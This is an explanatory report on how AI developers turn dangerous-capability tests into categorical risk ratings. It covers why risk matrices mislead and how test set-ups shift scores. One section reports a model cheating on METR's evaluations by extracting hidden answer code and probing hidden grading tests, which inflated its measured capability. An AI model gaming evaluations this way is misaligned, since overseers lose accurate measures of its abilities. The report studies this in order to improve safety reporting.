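# Categorical risk ratings in AI developers' safety reports: how they are made, what they leave out, and how to report better

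## What the ratings say, who issues them and who acts on them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as help with a biological weapon, and publish the findings in safety reports, often called system cards. Because the reports are long and technical, the companies summarize each group of tests with a categorical rating, a label chosen from a short ordered list. For example, in its report on o3-mini, a model released in early 2025, OpenAI rated the model in four areas on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. It rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity and Medium for persuasion, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and model autonomy (roughly, the ability to work and improve itself without human direction).

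Under OpenAI's rules for these ratings, it could release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only models that scored High or below. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capability, such as filters, access limits and security. In the text beneath the scorecard, OpenAI adds some detail that the grades leave out. It reports that o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium for autonomy, because its coding and research engineering had improved, but that it did too poorly on tests of real machine-learning research to be graded High.

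OpenAI has since dropped Low and Medium from its scale, but more developers now tie labels to safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI.

### From threat model to verdict

A rating starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a specific serious harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a moderately skilled attacker might use a model to break into a network he could not have breached alone. Developers follow up only some of these risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for doing so: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, a net addition to existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

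Staff then work out what ability a model would need to make the route possible, and they build a dangerous-capability evaluation to test for it. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Finally, the developer compares the evidence with a threshold, a level of capability to which it has attached certain safeguards, and announces a threshold verdict on whether the model has reached that level.

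The system card for o3, a later OpenAI model, contains both detailed test scores and a much shorter verdict. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, gave the model hacking challenges, and it solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The verdict, at the front of the card, came from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's safety leaders. The group reviewed OpenAI's own evaluations and determined that o3 did not reach the High threshold in cybersecurity or in either of the other areas that the company tracks.

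Seven successes in thirteen challenges is 54 per cent, but with so few challenges, another thirteen of the same difficulty might have produced a different figure. A 95% interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured result. Here it runs from about 29 to 77 per cent by the Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions. This interval accounts only for chance. If the testers had given the model poor tools or too little time, its true ability might lie well above the measured range, but the interval would be no wider.

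No formula converts such numbers into the verdict. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's automated tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, and the company sets in advance the score at which a model may have reached a threshold. A score below that mark can support a rule-out, a claim that tests show a model lacks a dangerous capability. A score above it is less conclusive, since a model may do well on the stand-in but fail at the real task. After such a score, OpenAI also consults experts and outside evaluators.

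As models improve, they score so high on some tests that developers can no longer use those tests to rule out a capability. These tests are called saturated, and the more of them a developer has, the more its verdict depends on judgement. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

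### The scales in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second scale to satisfy Californian and European law, with Tiers 1 to 3 for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, so one model can have both a level and a tier. The two frameworks may also define catastrophe differently. The newer one's definition includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

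Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets four thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the company's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1, for non-novel weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. It reaches CB-2, for novel weapons, if its help would let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The other two thresholds cover automated research and misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

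Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it rates risks in words. The summary table in the February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives these ratings without probabilities: "Very low" for automated research, "Very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by AI models and non-novel weapons, and "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

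Google DeepMind builds its scale around Critical Capability Levels. For each one, staff identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and define the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in April, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to either kind of level. Because a model might cross a critical level between assessments, the company sets an alert threshold slightly below it. When a model reaches that threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

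| Subject of the rating | Labels | What a label triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High, Critical | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| OpenAI, for legal purposes: capability in cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Review of the risk that remains after safeguards; no release while it exceeds acceptable levels |
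| Anthropic: capability to help with chemical or biological weapons | CB-1 and CB-2, each crossed or not crossed | CB-1: filters, access controls, security against theft of the model. CB-2: protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, plus warnings to policymakers |
| Anthropic: risk in four threat models, with safeguards counted in | Words such as "very low" and "low", with qualifiers | No set measure; executives weigh the risk against the benefits |
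| Google DeepMind: capability in CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research | Alert threshold; Critical Capability Level | Alert: assessment and response plan. Critical level: safeguards and a written safety case before outside release |
| Google DeepMind: lesser capability in CBRN; stealth and situational awareness | Tracked Capability Level | Assessment of remaining risk, with no safety case |

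### Capability, risk and precaution

Most of the labels in the table are capability ratings, which describe what a model can do. Anthropic's verbal levels are risk ratings, which describe how likely or how large the harm is, given capability, use and safeguards. The wording of the labels does little to distinguish the two. For example, OpenAI rated o3-mini "Medium risk" for autonomy and justified the rating by the model's skill at coding, which is a capability.

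Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, shows the difference. Tests had found high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, and the company kept the model behind its stricter protections (ASL-3). Taking these protections into account, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel weapons "Very low but not negligible". It gave novel weapons a higher risk label even though it judged the model not yet capable of helping a well-resourced team make them, probably because a novel weapon could do far more damage than anything on record and Anthropic regards this threat model as inherently uncertain. A "High" from OpenAI and a "low" from Anthropic could both be correct for two equally capable models.

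Risk ratings can also differ in which risk they measure. Anthropic discusses both the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk that the world would face if every developer had models and practices like its own. Google DeepMind derives a risk rating directly from a capability rating. If a model reaches none of its capability levels, the company deems the risk acceptable without separately estimating harm.

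Capability ratings also depend on the baseline with which the developer compares the model, because the same assistance looks larger against an older baseline. For its middle CBRN tier, OpenAI measures the help a novice gets beyond what the tools of 2021 provide. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

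In a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as having reached a risk level because it cannot rule this out, sometimes without direct evidence that the model has reached it. A reader who sees only the level cannot tell whether the developer observed the capability or failed to disprove it. OpenAI acknowledges making such designations as part of its safety margin. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Google DeepMind includes the uncertainty in its definition of the level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when staff "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

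Ratings in such cases lack a statement of confidence, meaning how good the evidence behind an estimate is, as distinct from how likely the harm is. Anthropic attached one to its February rating for novel weapons, but its August report combined confidence and likelihood in a single rating. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's arguments about misaligned models pointed to a very low risk, but it settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Someone who saw only the new label might conclude that the models had become more dangerous, which may also be true but is a different claim.

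### Who receives the verdicts

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is the first to review the reports on capabilities and safeguards. Its recommendation may range from approval to a demand for stronger protection, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives material changes to the governance framework. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees the risks for the purposes of European law.

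Under Anthropic's policy, company experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide on development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with the power to appoint directors, receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism only after this. The two bodies must approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway.

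The trustees have one means of checking a verdict, which is to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's history of the policy dates this power to April 2026. According to thezvi, the Trust did not use it for the August edition. Without a request, Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

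Governments become involved through the new laws and through voluntary notice from developers. OpenAI documents its assessments in model reports under the Californian and European rules. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company makes that assessment itself, so officials would learn of the evidence only if it concluded that the model met those conditions.

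Journalists work from the published report, and the risk label gets the most attention. When Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low in its August report, most coverage led with the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The outlet considered the finding in its headline more serious. That finding, an eleven-month gap in the filters, appeared in a later section of the report on chemical and biological weapons.

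Few of these readers can rerun a test, and not many will work through a document like the 186-page August report. The verdict alone may not give them enough information to decide well. Suppose a trustee is considering whether to press for a further safeguard that would cost $2 million and would avert $100 million of expected damage if the model really had the dangerous capability. The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of the capability exceeds 2 per cent, which is called the break-even probability. A developer might announce "below threshold" whether it puts the probability at 1 per cent or at 10, but the trustee should press for the safeguard only in the second case.

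## What is lost when a risk is put into a category

The trustee cannot tell 1 per cent from 10 because the developer's labels form an ordinal scale, as school grades do. An A is better than a B, but the distance between them has no fixed size. Probabilities form a ratio scale, on which 40 per cent is twice 20 per cent. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that converting a ratio scale into an ordinal one makes arithmetic on the values meaningless. Numbering the labels does not fix this. If an organization scores a high probability as 3 and a moderate impact as 2, their product of 6 does not measure anything.

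Readers cannot add up risks that are given only as labels. Anthropic's February table rated four kinds of risk in words, so nobody could work out the total risk from those ratings. A developer could reasonably call a risk of either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent "very low", but four independent risks of 1 per cent make a combined risk of almost 4 per cent, while four of 0.01 per cent make about 0.04 per cent.

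### Ranking errors in risk matrices

Much of the theory of what labels lose comes from research on risk matrices. A risk matrix is a table whose rows are bands of probability, whose columns are bands of severity, and whose cells contain ratings such as Low or High. Organizations use them for subjects ranging from highway construction to terrorism. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) compared the ratings with numerical measures of risk. The usual measure is expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity. A four-cell matrix is enough to show his main results.

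Suppose losses can reach $100 million, and the matrix divides probability at 50 per cent and loss at $50 million. A hazard is Low if it falls in the lower half for both, High if it falls in the upper half for both, and Medium otherwise. Low hazards then have an expected loss of at most $25 million, and High hazards have at least that much, so a High hazard is always worse than a Low one. But a Medium hazard can have an expected loss of anything from almost nothing to $50 million, so it may be less bad than a Low hazard or worse than a High one.

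If hazards are spread evenly across this matrix, only about one random pair in eight consists of a Low and a High hazard. For the other pairs, the labels give only a probable order or none at all. Cox calls this poor resolution and finds that typical matrices may rank fewer than 10 per cent of random pairs correctly and unambiguously.

He also describes range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. In the example, a 1 per cent chance of losing $60 million and a 49 per cent chance of losing $99 million are both Medium, although the second has about eighty times the expected loss. The ratings can even come out in the wrong order:

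| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely but small | 60% | $15 million | $9 million | Medium |
| Middling | 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Low |
| Unlikely but large | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Medium |

The hazard with the lowest rating has the highest expected loss. In each row the percentage and the millions add up to 75, so more severe hazards are always less probable. Cox used a relation of this form, frequency = z − severity, to show when ratings do worse than chance.

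In this example, every Low hazard on the line has an expected loss of at least $12.5 million, and every Medium hazard has a smaller one. A reader who ranks hazards by their labels is therefore wrong whenever two labels differ. If hazards are spread evenly along the line, a third are Low and two thirds are Medium, so the labels differ in four pairs out of nine. In the other five pairs the reader has to guess, and will be right about half the time. Overall, the reader would rank 28 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin.

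Ratings can thus be, in Cox's phrase, "worse than useless" when probability and severity are negatively correlated. If the percentage and the number of millions were always equal, every hazard would be rated Low or High, and no two hazards would be ranked in the wrong order. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect negative correlation to be common, because organizations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare. AI misuse probably follows the same pattern, since petty fraud is far more common than attempts at mass killing.

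Krisper retells an example of Cox's based on an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but each small spill counts as negligible in severity. The first leak is therefore rated Medium and the second High, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by building a matrix for twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition under which a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection rated medium had a higher expected harm than those rated low. The matrix got the ranking wrong only after the researchers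 added invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that organizations can keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. The test was rough because the researchers had to judge severity themselves, in steps of a factor of ten.

Better matrix design removes some of the errors, but cells with straight edges cannot exactly follow the downward-sloping curves that connect hazards with equal expected loss. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late blog, 2009) explains Cox's modest first requirement, that every hazard in the top category (red) be worse than every hazard in the bottom one (green). A red cell then cannot share an edge with a green one, because the equal-loss curve through the middle of that edge would leave some green hazards above it and some red ones below.

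Cox adds two rules. A small change must not move a hazard straight from green to red, and equal risks must have the same colour at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix satisfies all the rules. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. With equal bands, even this matrix rates the most severe harm green whenever its probability is in the bottom third, whether that is 30 per cent or one in a million.

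### What the oil industry's matrices add

Organizations create further errors when they turn labels into scores. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed 30 papers that recommend matrices to the oil and gas industry. Every paper broke at least one of Cox's rules, and in eight of them a hazard in a red cell could have a lower expected loss than one in a yellow cell. The reviewers also reworked a published example about a well that loses fluid during drilling:

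| Outcome | Probability | Assumed loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 20 (ranked first) | 6 (ranked second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 15 (ranked second) | 8 (ranked third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 12 (ranked third) | 5 (ranked first) |

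Each score is a probability score multiplied by a severity score. Reversing the numbering, as five of the 30 papers do, moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. By expected loss, the blowout is about twice as serious as either of the other outcomes. Even this may be too low, because the top severity category includes every loss above $20 million and the reviewers assumed a loss of $50 million. A disaster that cost $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout, would get the same score.

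Talbot (2023), a practitioner who promotes risk-assessment software, objects in *Yet another article about risk matrices* that the example's "blowout" and "well-control issues" are bundles of risks with many causes, which no tool could rate. Vague inputs would harm any method, but they do not explain why the ranking changes with the numbering.

The cut-offs between categories were just as arbitrary. When Thomas and colleagues shifted them slightly, a different outcome could rank first. Definitions also varied across the industry. One paper defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years.

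People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In the six papers with enough data, 83 per cent of the probability scores were in the middle categories. The reviewers call this a bias, while Talbot's explanation is that companies have already dealt with their likely catastrophes and do not list trivial risks. Both may be true, and either way most of the ratings do little to distinguish one risk from another.

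### When a label leads to the wrong decision

Most capability ratings for AI models have only one dimension, so they avoid the errors that come from multiplying scores but are still subject to range compression. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability ratings often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. As a result, they can also put models in the wrong order of risk. For example, a model rated High that only vetted customers can use may pose less risk than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download.

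Range compression causes losses when someone has to act on the label. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 units and prevents a harm of 100 units if the model has a certain dangerous capability. If the probability that it does is p, the expected harm without the safeguard is 100 × p, which equals the safeguard's cost when p is 5 per cent. This break-even probability is the cost of the safeguard divided by the harm it would prevent.

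Suppose model A has a 2 per cent chance of having the capability and model B has a 45 per cent chance. If the developer reports "below threshold" whenever the chance is under 50 per cent, both models get this label.

| | Model A (2%) | Model B (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the safeguard | 2 | 45 |
| Cost with the safeguard | 5 | 5 |
| Better choice | Go without | Add the safeguard |

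A director who knew the probabilities would protect only model B, at a total expected cost of 7. One who skipped the safeguard for both models because of the label would face an expected cost of 47. A more cautious director, knowing the label could cover such different cases, might protect both models for 10, which is far less than 47 but 3 more than protecting only model B.

The director makes the wrong decision because the developer's cut-off is at 50 per cent and the director's is at 5. Any model between the two gets a reassuring label although it needs the safeguard. If the developer's cut-off were at 1 per cent, models between 1 and 5 per cent would get an alarming label, and a director who acted on it would pay more for protection than it is worth. The size of the mistake is the difference between 100 × p and 5. It is 40 units for model B but would be only 1 for a model at 6 per cent,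 so a slight mismatch between the cut-offs does little damage. A label serves a reader only if its cut-off matches the reader's own, or if no model falls between the two.

One label cannot suit every reader's decision, because readers have different options. If a harm would cost 100 units, extra monitoring that costs 1 unit and prevents the harm is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1 per cent, while a delay that costs 30 units and prevents it is worthwhile only above 30 per cent. If a safeguard would prevent only half the harm, the probability needed to justify it doubles.

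Readers also differ in how much they mind a given loss. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, illustrates this with a forecast of what earthquakes might cost over twenty years. A decision-maker who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, but one whose threshold is higher than about 27.8 units does not. Wall goes too far in concluding that colours and scores are "meaningless" unless the decision-maker has set them, since even someone else's label narrows the possibilities. But readers cannot safely act on that label without knowing the cut-off.

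AI developers seldom state their cut-offs as probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0 per cent for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it gives no probability for any specific risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the same weakness across the industry, where threshold definitions are largely qualitative, based on capability, or both. A reader of "below threshold" has to guess how much help the developer would count as dangerous and how sure the developer had to be that the model could not provide it.

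### How little a label can carry

Information theory sets a limit, measured in bits, on how much anyone can learn from a label. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A scale with n labels carries at most log₂ n bits, so OpenAI's old four-level scale could carry at most 2 bits and a threshold verdict can carry at most 1.

A scale's verdicts provide the most information on average only if all its labels are equally common. If nine verdicts in ten are "below" and the rest are "above", readers can usually guess the verdict in advance, and the average falls to −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. A "below" provides about 0.15 bits and an "above" about 3.3.

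Test results can carry much more information than a category. Pattern Labs tested o3 on 19 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard challenges. There are 20 × 14 × 5 = 1,400 possible combinations of the number solved at each level, so the three scores can carry at most about 10.5 bits.

More bits are not always more useful. The director in the example needs only one: whether the probability is above 5 per cent. A verdict with its cut-off at 50 per cent also provides up to one bit, but if the verdict is "below 50 per cent", the director still doesn't know whether the probability is above 5 per cent.

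### The case for categories

Developers use risk labels as triggers, which set off an action such as adding a safeguard, and as summaries, which stand in for the evidence when people cannot read all of it. The case for using categories is much stronger for triggers than for summaries.

The best argument for labels is that they tie findings to actions agreed in advance. Before the test results arrive, a company does not know which product a rule will delay, so it may accept a rule that it would later resist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a review of the first OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, credits both companies with committing to specific measures at each level. Release decisions also need a cut-off, because a company either releases a model or holds it back.

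A vague cut-off weakens the commitment, however. An early Anthropic threshold referred to a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. The Federation of American Scientists warned that developers could have an incentive to exploit such wording, since safeguards are expensive. Carmakers have a similar incentive. Krisper explains that under their industry's safety standard, moving a borderline hazard down one level can halve the effort of developing a product, and that the border between "a few times a year" and "once a month or more often" is unclear.

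A numerical cut-off would bind a developer at least as firmly as a verbal one. Some labels, such as Anthropic's verbal risk ratings, have no set action attached, so this argument doesn't support using them.

Categories also help developers avoid false precision. Nobody has data on how often AI models contribute to catastrophes, and an estimate such as 2.3 per cent would wrongly suggest that someone does. The Federation of American Scientists wants developers to quantify their thresholds as far as possible, but it accepts that too much quantification would be a mistake while the science is at an early stage.

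A range is usually better than a label. If a developer thinks the probability is between 10 and 60 per cent and reports that range, a reader whose break-even probability is 5 per cent will know that the safeguard is worthwhile. If the developer had to choose between "above" and "below" a cut-off of 50 per cent, the reader would not learn that the choice was close. Experts sometimes cannot agree on a range, but a single label would hide that disagreement too.

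When a rating triggers safeguards, an auditor can fairly easily check whether a model rated High received the ones required. It is harder to check whether the model deserved the rating. Cox warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. The International Organization for Standardization recommends risk matrices but lists significant variation between raters as one of their limitations. When a rating is based on what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement, an auditor can confirm who made the judgement and what they read, but has no exact threshold to check the result against.

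Probabilities can be checked in a different way, by comparing them with how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance should happen. Catastrophes are too rare for this check, but developers could apply it to forecasts of test results.

Finally, categories are quick to use. Talbot argues that matrices are cost-effective for urgent or simple risks, such as manual handling, and that competent users combine them with other evidence. Even Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than nothing because it makes people discuss the risks. But they knew of no study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Talbot acknowledges that there is little research on their benefits.

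A rating that is quick to read is less useful if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a study by Cambridge's Winton Centre, members of the public got only 7 of 18 comparisons right with one kind of risk matrix. A probability such as "2 per cent" also takes no longer to read than "below threshold".

Talbot also replies to the critics that nobody should allocate money from a matrix alone. Under the international standard for risk management, a separate evaluation comes first. This is a good answer for a company's own staff, who have the evidence behind the rating, but trustees and officials who receive only the rating cannot carry out that evaluation.

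A label that correctly triggers a safeguard can still mislead readers about the evidence. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 10 per cent, and the safeguard is worth adding whenever that chance is above 5 per cent. The developer should then rate the model High as a precaution and add the safeguard. But a journalist who took "High" as a summary of the evidence would report that the model had the capability, which is probably false. If the developer printed "10 per cent" beside the label, the model would get the same safeguard and the journalist could report the risk correctly.

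## How the test set-up moves the score behind a rating

When a developer prints "10 per cent" beside a label, the main evidence for the figure is usually test scores. These depend on elicitation and the rest of the test set-up as well as on the model. Choices that save money or effort mostly lower the score, which makes a "below threshold" verdict more likely. A few choices raise it, such as testing a model's hacking on an undefended network.

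### Prompts, tools and test software

In tests of long tasks, a model works through a harness, which is software that gives the model prompts and tools, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much of its earlier work it can see.

ARC Prize, a non-profit, tests AI models on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports the model's scores with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long sessions so that the model could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

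| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. A tester who tried every effort level with the Standard harness would still have missed much of what Astra could do.

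ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Developers face the same choice when they test for dangerous capabilities, which ARC-AGI-3 does not do. To rule out a dangerous capability, they need the stronger set-up, with the developer's features, because an attacker who uses the developer's product may get those features too.

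OpenAI had already found the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retained reasoning and condensed sessions. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had good reason to look for those settings, because a high score on a test of general reasoning is good publicity, but a developer has less reason to look for them on a test of dangerous capability, where a high score may delay a product.

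ARC Prize labels each result with its harness, but the label is easily lost when others report the score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the gap on the same harness was 55 percentage points instead of 92. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference in harness.

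### Attempts and computing budget

Testers also decide how many attempts a model gets and what counts as a success. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that completes an attack in 7 per cent of attempts therefore has about an even chance of completing it at least once in ten. Testers might report this model's score as 7 per cent, or they might count the attack as completed if any of the ten attempts succeeds.

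The more useful figure depends on the threat model. An attacker who practises on their own copy of some software can try as often as they like, while one whose first mistake sets off an alarm may get only one try.

Testers give each attempt a computing budget, often set in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens fails, even if it was making progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security firm, raised the limits in tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

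AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points.

The finding may not hold outside cybersecurity, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks. Where it does hold, a low token limit makes a "below threshold" rating more likely. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so cost is a weak reason to set a low limit on a single run, but costs add up in a full evaluation, which needs many tasks and several repeats of each. Readers often cannot tell what limit the testers used. Some organizations now report it,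 but AISI calls the practice "not yet consistent".

### How testers score cheating

Some models pass tests by breaking the rules. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden grading tests.

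METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical rule, under which a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week.

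| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict with a 40-hour pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

Whether the model got the safeguards would depend only on the scoring rule. The 95% interval in the first row allows only for chance and stops at 40 hours, so a reader who saw only that row would have had no warning of this.

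Each rule rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, assumes that the model could not have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved all of them. Excluding those attempts assumes that the model cheated about equally on tasks it could and could not solve, and it also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The true figure probably lies between the first and last rows, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

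Undetected cheating raises the score because testers record it as honest success. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats.

The choice of rule can also change a model's rank. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, but at 270 hours it would have looked like a huge advance.

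METR published all three estimates and said that none was robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information.

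### Which version of the model the testers used

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail a test of weapons knowledge because it refuses to answer. Removing the refusals usually raises the score. A capability rating should rest on tests with the refusals removed, since users sometimes find ways around them and someone who stole the model could train them away. A risk rating should also account for how well the refusals work.

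OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably without refusals. METR discloses this but does not say in its post which version produced the time horizons.

Testers can also give a model extra training on tasks like those in the test, which tends to raise its score. Skipping this step makes a "below threshold" verdict more likely. This matters most for a model that anyone can download, because outsiders can do the training themselves. Neither METR's post nor the two AISI posts on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, mention any extra training.

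Those two posts also show that a model may improve between tests without changing its name. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, covers "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version saved further into the model's development. This checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May.

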